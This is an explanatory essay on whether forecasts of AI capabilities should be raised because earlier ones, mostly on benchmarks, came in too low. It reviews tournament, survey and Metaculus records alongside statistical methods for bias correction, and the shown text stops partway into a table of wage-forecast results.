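# Should Forecasters Raise Their AI Forecasts Because Past Ones Were Too Low?

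## What does it mean to adjust a forecast for past errors?

A forecast of AI capabilities predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when. It might give the score that the best system will reach on a test by the end of next year, or the year in which a system will first do a professional programmer's job. When the date comes, anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome. Adjusting for past errors means using these comparisons to change the next forecast before its outcome is known. A forecaster whose last ten predictions were about ten points too low could add ten points to the eleventh, add five, or leave it unchanged.

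Adjusting for past errors matters for AI because many forecasts made since about 2021 proved too low, especially on standardised tests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts and those of experts, company heads and the public, and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred. Even if he is right, whether forecasters should raise all their current forecasts to compensate depends partly on the kind of forecast and on how "too low" is measured.

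### Forms of forecast

Most AI forecasts give the value something will reach by a date, the date of a milestone, or a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes all three. It describes a survey the Institute ran in April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions.

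Panelists forecast a value by a date, a date for a milestone, and the probability of an event. For the first, the median expert estimated that by the end of 2026 an AI system would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. For the second, the median expert answered that a system would manage tasks of eight hours or more at the same success rate in 2030, and the median superforecaster answered 2028. For the third, the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a system that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

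The hours in those answers are a *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled human, and the horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds about four times in five at tasks that take a skilled human three hours. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself takes. The same system's 50% horizon is longer, since succeeding half the time is easier, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

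The *median* forecast is the middle one when all the forecasts are put in order. A single forecaster also has a median year, the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. An arrival in 2045 would be little reason to think that forecast was wrong.

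A forecast can be tested at its *resolution*, when the question is settled based on the outcome. Many AI questions resolve based on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Recorded outcomes can change, though, and some questions never resolve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the error even though the forecast had not changed. Another question, about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its models' persuasive abilities, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

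Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a score depends not only on the AI system but also on the benchmark's version, how testers prompt the system, how much computing they allow it and how they score the results. The choice of outcome can even determine whether a forecast looks too low or too high. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolation from benchmarks implies tasks 33 and 41 times as long. (The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks.) A forecast of METR's number could therefore be too low, while the same forecast, read as a claim about ordinary work, was much too high.

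### Who makes the forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts the main forecasting methods into expert surveys, crowd platforms and markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. Language models drafted most of the review under human direction.

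In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. The question's wording made a bigger difference than the year between surveys. When researchers were asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. On Metaculus, which pools predictions from many volunteers and scores them for accuracy, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a less demanding definition of AGI than most.

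Modelling groups base their forecasts on inputs or trends. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median forecast of around 2050. Epoch AI and METR measure how fast computing power and test performance are growing and extrapolate from those trends.

Superforecasters usually work in tournaments and panels. In 2022, the largest tournament on catastrophic risks asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews that tournament. AI systems are a newer kind of forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, though how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question is unsettled.

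These groups have different habits and information, so a correction that suits one may not suit another. If surveyed researchers' forecasts were ten years too late, the forecast on a platform whose users had already moved their predicted date by decades is not necessarily ten years too late.

### Error, bias and calibration

The *signed error* of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, was 62% and the outcome was 82%, an error of +20 points. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, an error of −7.1 points. Ignoring signs, the average error is about 13.6 points, which measures how far off the forecasters were. Keeping the signs gives an average of about +6.5 points, which measures how much of that error ran in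 a single direction. For dates, underestimating progress gives a negative error instead of a positive one, so a milestone forecast for 2030 that arrives in 2028 has an error of −2 years.

*Bias* is an average signed error that differs from zero for lasting reasons. Epoch AI's account of the revenue question in the same survey gives an example of such a reason. The question asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey organisers gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date because it relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. An out-of-date starting figure lowers the forecast of anything that grows, every time, so it would cause a bias. But it explains only part of the miss. Epoch AI calculates that forecasters who tripled an up-to-date figure would have arrived at $19.2 billion, and the outcome was $30.4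 billion. The rest of the miss might come from a lasting reluctance to forecast very fast growth or from one unusual year, and a single miss is not enough to tell which.

*Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches results. Events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time, and her 80% intervals, the ranges she is 80% sure contain the outcome, should contain it about 80% of the time. In the 2025 survey, 87% of respondents' intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, compared with 58% for revenue. This is only a rough check of calibration, because each question had a single outcome and respondents tended to make similar errors.

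Bias and poor calibration need different corrections. If outcomes fall outside a forecaster's intervals too often, but equally often above and below her central estimates, she should widen the intervals and keep the central estimates the same. Shifting the central estimates is called *bias correction*, and it makes sense only when the errors tend to go in one direction.

### One miss, several sizes

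Suppose the best AI system scores 20% on a test today, so its odds of solving a problem are 1:4. A forecaster expects the odds to double every six months. After a year they would have doubled twice, to 1:1, so her median forecast is 50%. Suppose they actually double every four months. After a year they have doubled three times, to 2:1, and the best score is 67%.

Her forecast was 17 points too low. Measured in time, the result came six months early, because her curve would have reached 67% at month 18. The error in months depends on which score is used, though, since the actual score reached 50% in month 8 instead of month 12, only four months early. The error can also be judged using probabilities. Suppose she had given a 25% chance to a score of two-thirds or more. An event she thought unlikely happened, but events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four, so she need not change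 anything on this evidence alone.

Suppose she makes exactly the same mistake about speed on two other tests, one where scores start near the bottom of the scale and one where they start near the top.

| Score at the start | Forecast for month 12 | Outcome at month 12 | Miss in points | Miss in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 14% | 6.5 | 6 |
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 17 | 6 |
| 80% | 94% | 97% | 3 | 6 |

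If she added the middle row's 17-point error to every forecast, she would predict 24% on the hardest test, which is far too high, and 111% on the easiest. If she instead assumed that progress was one and a half times as fast as she had thought, she would correct all three forecasts. Forecasters call this ratio the *pace multiplier*. It works here because the example assumes progress follows a simple curve, but on a real test she would have to guess the curve's shape.

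Todd admits he had not appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size on a logarithmic curve as one from 10% to 20%. But a logarithmic scale is only one way to measure progress. Costa took six systems that had sat both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and estimated how much a gain on the old exam was worth on the new one. A slope of 1 means that gains carry over one for one. The slope was 0.98 on a scale based on odds, 1.31 in plain percentage points, and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Six systems are too few to show which scale is right, but the results show that the same scores can look like steady progress or a change of pace depending on the scale.

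Real misses have the same ambiguity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which was 19 points above the forecast for 2026 and about five years early. According to a comment on the post, the problem set held only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The miss can fairly be described as five years or as about three problems (the gap between 14% and 33% of 15), and a forecaster who corrected for five years would make a much larger adjustment than one who corrected for three problems.

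### Fast progress and low forecasts

Three claims need separate evidence: that AI progress is fast, that past forecasts of it were too low, and that current forecasts are too low. People often conflate them.

Measurements of AI systems are enough to show that progress is fast. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news account of METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. A forecaster who had predicted tenfold growth in a year would have made no error, even though the trend is very steep.

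Fast progress does not always mean that forecasts were too low. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the year-end best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The best score at the time of the forecasts was 2%, or 24% once OpenAI had announced its model o3. The match was partly luck, because forecasts made before the o3 announcement were too low and those made after it were somewhat too high, so the errors roughly cancelled. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose that year, but by less than forecasters had expected.

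Showing that forecasts were too low requires dated forecasts and their resolutions. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. But everyone, including those superforecasters, has since seen that result. Metaculus users who moved their median for AGI from 2070 to 2033 may have corrected most or all of an earlier error, or overcorrected. Adding the old error to the new forecast would then count it twice.

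The claim that today's forecasts are too low concerns questions that have not resolved, so it can't yet be checked against outcomes. Sometimes there is direct evidence for it. On 8 May 2026, while the Institute's survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The median expert in the survey forecast 3.4 hours for the end of December, more than seven months later. The METR result was a good reason to think that forecast too low, regardless of past errors. Most questions, especially those that run to 2030 or beyond, have no such early evidence. For these, the case for raising a forecast rests largely on the record of past errors and on the assumption that whatever caused them still affects today's forecasts. The question is whether that record justifies raising today's forecasts, and if so, by how much and for which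 questions.

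## How large and how consistent were the underestimates?

Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes from benchmark questions. On other subjects the record is mixed and includes some overestimates. The clearest results come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts about catastrophic risks in 2022.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They spent four months making forecasts, arguing about them and revising them. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

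Three of the AI questions concerned benchmark scores: on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests; on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam; and on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. A fourth concerned gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what then happened:

| Result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
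|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The averages are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. If these are chances of a result at least as good as the real one, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, with a lot of scatter. The superforecasters were far below that on every question. The experts' record is less bad than it first looks, since 43.5% is nearly an even bet, and 21% and 25% are not long odds. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra reports that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, thinks the researchers in this tournament did reasonably well on MATH and MMLU. (The miss in a contest he had run a year earlier was much larger: superforecasters expected about 13% on MATH by June 2022, and the best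 system scored 50%.)

The olympiad result should be discounted somewhat for a different reason. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and a question like that can resolve early only if the event happens early. If no system had reached gold standard by 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for giving gold by that date a low probability. Counting early resolutions of this kind therefore selects for underestimates. The fixed-date benchmark questions don't have this problem.

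The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

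The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts on the two subjects were presumably different people, so this may be a coincidence. Someone who had learned to trust the experts' higher forecasts from the AI questions alone would have done badly on carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant.

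Individual forecasters were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so they don't show that extending trends beats human judgment on AI. They do suggest that a forecaster who wants to correct a low AI forecast should first check whether it fell below the trend, and why.

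The tournament's forecast of AI training costs could turn out to be a much bigger miss. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Cotra thought a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's full report pointed out that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after the discussion, while the superforecasters moved up only a little. If Cotra's expectation is closer to the truth, debate between the two groups made the experts' forecast worse.

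### Metaculus's AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money to encourage careful forecasting. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and an Open Philanthropy analyst tested the forecasts on those questions for bias.

The combined Metaculus forecast for each question is a probability distribution, and the analyst found the percentile at which the real outcome fell. An outcome at the 80th percentile means that the crowd had put 80% of its probability on lower values, so its forecast was on the low side. Where a lower number meant faster progress, the analyst reversed the scale. If a crowd has no bias, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions.

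For the 69 questions together, a statistical test found no departure from an even spread, and so no sign of bias. That changed when the analyst split the questions into four categories:

- Benchmark scores came out higher than the crowd expected.
- Measures of computing power, such as the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, came out lower.
- Counts of new research papers in particular subfields of AI also came out lower.
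- Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, came out slightly lower, but by an amount that chance could easily explain.

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between benchmarks and the other categories. In a regression with benchmarks as the baseline, the other three categories all had lower percentiles, each with a p-value below 0.01. The confidence interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power and papers, but it overlapped slightly with the one for the economic category.

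The forecasts showed no overall bias because their errors cancelled out. A forecaster who looked only at the pooled result would make no correction and keep underestimating benchmarks. Raising every forecast because the benchmark forecasts were too low would have made those for computing power and publications worse.

The overestimates count less against the general pattern if those questions didn't measure AI progress, and the analyst doubted that some of them did. Scientists mostly use the supercomputers on that list for numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI systems. The number of preprints in a subfield over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Without these questions, the crowd was too low on benchmarks and about right or a little too high on economic measures. Its accuracy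 therefore still differed between tests and wider effects, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

The crowd's overestimates were often large too. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The biggest surprises went in both directions and included questions on computing power, economic measures, and scores on text and image benchmarks. The analyst saw no common cause.

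Forecast length made no visible difference to scores, which were no worse on questions that ran for about two years than on those that ran for less than one. This is some evidence that lessons from one-year questions apply to two-year questions, but it doesn't show that they apply to forecasts for 2040.

Earlier Metaculus questions do not show underestimation. The 34 resolved questions from a set that ran in late 2019 and early 2020 showed no evidence of bias, but they were too few to break down by category. In July 2021, a separate analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts leaned towards *faster* progress than occurred. Most of the questions in the AI Progress tournament came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards. The analyst also warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

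### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the same survey of published AI researchers four times. Respondents estimate when AI will reach milestones such as beating the best human players at a video game or writing a school essay. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so those predictions can be scored.

According to Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who answered in 2016 were reasonably calibrated, but AI improved more slowly than they expected at games and robotics and more quickly at language, including programming. An analyst who later scored the milestones gave the researchers a *Brier score* of 0.21. This is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so zero is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

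The same analyst then tested a version of the correction. Raising the forecasts by dividing the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29, and multiplying it by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26. Both shifts did harm, as one would expect, because the errors on robotics and on language ran in opposite directions.

The 2022 round was less accurate. In the middle of that year, researchers predicted that several language tasks were years away, including writing an essay for a high-school history class and answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. These misses are among the most embarrassing in the record, because benchmark surprises earlier in 2022 had already given researchers a warning. They all involved language models, and the same two releases resolved them all.

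The survey's most widely quoted result can't be scored yet. It is the year by which respondents think there is an even chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the dates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. (The journal article on the 2023 round, by Korzekwa and co-authors, puts the change between 2022 and 2023 at 13 years instead of 12.) The estimated wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

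The much later dates for the automation of all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years after that round's date for high-level machine intelligence, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job.

A few things limit what these shifts can tell us:

- **Who answered.** Almost all the questions stayed the same between rounds, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, but the respondents did not. There were 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts also went from inviting authors at two publication venues to inviting authors at six, according to the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some of the 2023 jump may therefore come from a different mix of researchers.
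- **Who didn't.** Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.
- **How wide the spread is.** A median year hides most of the distribution. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead, a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Next to a range of 55 years, a shift of five years is small.

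More basically, these forecasts have changed but have not yet resolved. The three moves in the same direction show that researchers came to think earlier dates were too late, but not whether 2042 is still too late, about right or too early.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has answered regular surveys since mid-2025, is the best source on recent forecasts. Two of its results point clearly to underestimation, and both are about benchmarks.

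The first is the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and its median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The site that runs the benchmark changes its problems over time, and scores on later sets could be lower. But the question resolves on the best score, so the Forecasting Research Institute says the outcome will be at least 33%. The institute says the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

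That judgement applies to the median, but the panel disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The 2026 miss gives those superforecasters much less reason, if any, to raise their forecasts than it gives the median expert.

The second result is METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest on METR's list was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, METR's result for the Mythos preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, passed the public's forecast. With almost eight months left in the year, the best horizon had to grow by another 10% to pass the experts' forecast and by 13% to pass the superforecasters'.

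METR's list changes when METR tests a new model, so the jump from 1.5 to 3.1 hours in under three weeks does not mean that AI systems improved that much in that time. The panel probably started from an out-of-date figure, as respondents did for the revenue question in the 2025 survey.

The panel appears to have started from a low number and then applied a slow growth rate to it. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that had applied to the 80% horizon from April onwards, 1.5 hours would have become about 7.5 by the end of the year, more than twice the panel's forecast.

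The experts' longer-range forecast implies even slower progress. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours in about 17 months, by the autumn of 2027. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless the experts expected a slowdown, which they may have had good reasons to do, although medians from separate questions don't need to fit together. If progress doesn't slow, the error on the 2030 question will be larger than the error on the 2026 question.

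The panel's two misses came to light before the deadline. We can tell that a forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 was too low as soon as a system passes it, but we can't tell that it was too high until the year is over. So even if forecasters have no bias, the known errors on such questions before the deadline will all be underestimates. Both misses are real, and the first is large, but we can't fairly count the panel's errors until all the questions with the same deadline have resolved.

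The size of the underestimates also differs among groups. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. Even people who forecast much faster progress have recently said their forecasts were too slow. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the current acceleration due to AI "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their forecasts earlier, though they were reacting to an uncertain METR estimate of the speed of progress, not to a resolved question.

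### The direction of each error

The 2025 survey figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In the table, an underestimate is a forecast of less or slower progress than occurred. For public concern, it would be a forecast of less concern than there turned out to be.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Language and programming milestones | Dates varied | Earlier than forecast | Underestimate |
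| AI researchers, 2016 | Game and robotics milestones | Dates varied | Later than forecast | Overestimate |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Benchmark scores | Crowd distributions | Higher than forecast | Underestimate |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Computing power and paper counts | Crowd distributions | Lower than forecast | Overestimate |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Economic measures | Crowd distributions | Slightly lower | Slight overestimate, perhaps chance |
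| Superforecasters, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | About 13% | 50% | Underestimate |
| AI researchers, 2022 | School essays, factual answers | Years away | Within months | Underestimate |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | MATH, MMLU and QuALITY results | Experts 21–44% likely, superforecasters 7–20% | Occurred | Underestimate, mild for experts |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Experts 8.6% likely, superforecasters 2.3% | Occurred | Underestimate |
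| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Cost of renewable hydrogen, 2024 | Experts $3.50/kg, superforecasters $4.50/kg | $7.50/kg | Overestimate |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | Experts 0.60 Mt, superforecasters 0.32 Mt | 0.01 Mt | Overestimate |
| 2025 survey | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Underestimate |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Underestimate |
| 2025 survey | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Underestimate |
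| 2025 survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| 2025 survey | RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Overestimate |
| 2025 survey | Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | Overestimate |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Underestimate |
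| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probable underestimate |

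## Why would a run of one-sided errors justify raising forecasts now?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. People who want to raise today's forecasts for that reason usually rely on a simple idea: a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict her own errors. If she can, she should have used the prediction to make a better forecast. The argument goes like this:

1. A forecaster's estimate of a score should be the average of the scores she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.
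2. Her record is part of what she knows. Suppose her last five estimates were all well below the results.
3. If that record leads her to expect the next result to beat her estimate too, then her estimate is lower than her own average.
4. She should therefore raise it now, by as much as she expects it to fall short.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because a run of past errors doesn't always give her a reason to expect another.

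### Expecting to change your mind

The same reasoning applies to probabilities, under the name *conservation of expected evidence*. The derivation in LessWrong's *Conservation of expected evidence*, a wiki entry from an online forum about reasoning, rests on one identity. Let H be a claim, for example that an AI system will pass some test by 2028, and let E be evidence that may turn up next year, such as a strong new model:

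P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by her chance of ending up with each. If she thinks that average is higher than today's figure, her probabilities are inconsistent.

Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be alarmingly capable. She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if someone asks her for a number, she may say 10%, because the future model doesn't yet feel real to her. When GPT-6 arrives and is as capable as she expected, her number jumps, although its arrival mostly confirms what she already believed.

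Carlsmith says he made this mistake. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist, but he realised he expected to be much more worried than that when he faced one.

The identity also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large increase in her probability is. If she sees a chance *q* of one day multiplying her probability *p* by *x*, that possibility alone contributes *q* × *x* × *p* to her average. The average has to equal *p*, so *q* can't exceed 1/*x*. If she gives an event a 5% chance today, she can think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever put it at 50%. If she thinks that chance is 30%, her probability today should be at least 15%.

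This argument assumes that the forecaster trusts her future judgement. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a phobia of flying who knows he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane. He shouldn't raise his estimate in advance. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to raise her AI forecasts after the next big launch has reason to raise them now only if she would be responding to the model's results, not to the excitement around it.

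### One-sided errors without bias

A forecaster can often predict the direction of her next error without having made a mistake. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. He is 99% sure that his confidence will rise, but the rise would be small, and the 1% chance of a drop to zero balances it.

The same thing can happen with benchmark forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks a score will reach 50% if the current trend holds, which she considers 80% likely, and 30% if it stalls. She forecasts the average, 46%. If her probabilities are right, she will be 4 points too low four times in five and 16 points too high one time in five. With five independent questions like this, there is about a one-in-three chance that she will be too low on all of them (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). So a run of underestimates is weak evidence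 of bias, and the size of the errors matters more. Misses of 19 or 20 points, like those on LiveCodeBench Pro and Cybench, are hard to explain as the small, frequent errors such forecasts produce.

Another problem is that step 1 of the argument is about averages, while most published AI forecasts are medians. If a company has a 60% chance of earning $10 billion and a 40% chance of earning $40 billion, the correct median is $10 billion, but the average is $22 billion. Over many such forecasts, correct medians would be $12 billion too low on average. For anything that can grow several-fold, such as revenue, it is safer to check whether outcomes exceed the median more than half the time.

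Each month that passes without an event should usually push its expected date slightly later, so a series of moves to earlier dates is more surprising than it looks. Economists can test for predictable revisions using repeated forecasts of the same event. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study, uses forecasts of British inflation for a single date, made every month for about two years. If the forecasts are rational, a revision in one month shouldn't help predict the revision in the next. The AI Impacts surveys seem to fail that test, since their median year for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier with each new round, but the group of researchers who answered changed between rounds.

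Forecasters can also be biased on purpose. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, notes that a biased forecast can be optimal for a forecaster who loses more from one kind of error than from the other. For example, an academic might forecast too little AI progress because a failed prediction of rapid progress would embarrass her and an overcautious one wouldn't bother her. Her readers would still be wise to adjust her forecast upwards.

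### The assumption that the cause is still there

The average of past errors is a good guide to the next error only if whatever caused them is still present. In a teaching example, Cook tested the "naïve" method, which repeats the last known value, on crime statistics. Its errors averaged +181 from 1960 to 1980 and −101 from 1991 to 2012, both much further from zero than chance would explain. Over 1960 to 2012 the average was +22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A forecaster who measured the bias in 1980 and added 181 to each forecast from 1991 to 2012 would have changed the average error from −101 to −282.

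Bias in professional economic forecasts has also changed over time. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s found bias in surveys of economists, but Croushore found none over a longer period. He describes a cycle in which forecasters do well, then get worse, then improve their models in response to their errors. If AI forecasters go through the same cycle, a long run of underestimates might mean that the bias is about to shrink.

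A changing bias is also easy to miss. Ericsson reports in *Testing for and Estimating Arbitrarily Time-varying Forecast Bias* that standard tests typically found no bias in US government agencies' forecasts of federal debt from 1984 to 2012. When he used a method that lets the bias differ from year to year, he found large biases, especially when the economy was turning from growth to recession or back. Hendry (2005) argues in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* that sudden changes of this kind, which economists call structural breaks, are a bigger problem for forecasters than a lack of information.

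### Methods of correction

A forecaster who accepts the argument can correct her forecasts in several ways. The simplest is to work out the average signed error and add it to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = forecast + average of (outcome − forecast)

Some textbooks define the error as forecast minus outcome and subtract it instead, which gives the same result. For dates, the equivalent correction is to divide the forecast waiting time by the pace multiplier.

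*Intercept correction* is for forecasts that come from an equation. Suppose next quarter's value *y* depends on this quarter's as *y*(next) = *a* + *b* × *y*(now) + chance. If something in the economy shifts the constant *a*, every forecast from the old equation will be off. The forecaster can't observe the shift directly, but her latest error *e* contains it, so she adds that error at every future step:

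forecast for step *h* = *a* + *b* × forecast for step *h* − 1 + *e*

*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) proves that correcting a forecast by its latest error removes the bias completely if the constant shifted once, before the forecast began, and nothing else changed. But the latest error also includes that quarter's random variation, so the correction doubles the variance of the errors one step ahead and more than doubles it further ahead.

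They tried the method on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment, estimated on data up to 1979 and used to forecast up to 1993. The recession and the Thatcher government's policies may have changed how the three were related during the forecast period. The uncorrected forecasts of wages were too high. The table gives their results for the level of wages, in approximate percentages. The overall error, which combines the average error and the spread, is calculated here from their figures.

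| Quarters ahead | Correction | Average error | Spread of errors | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
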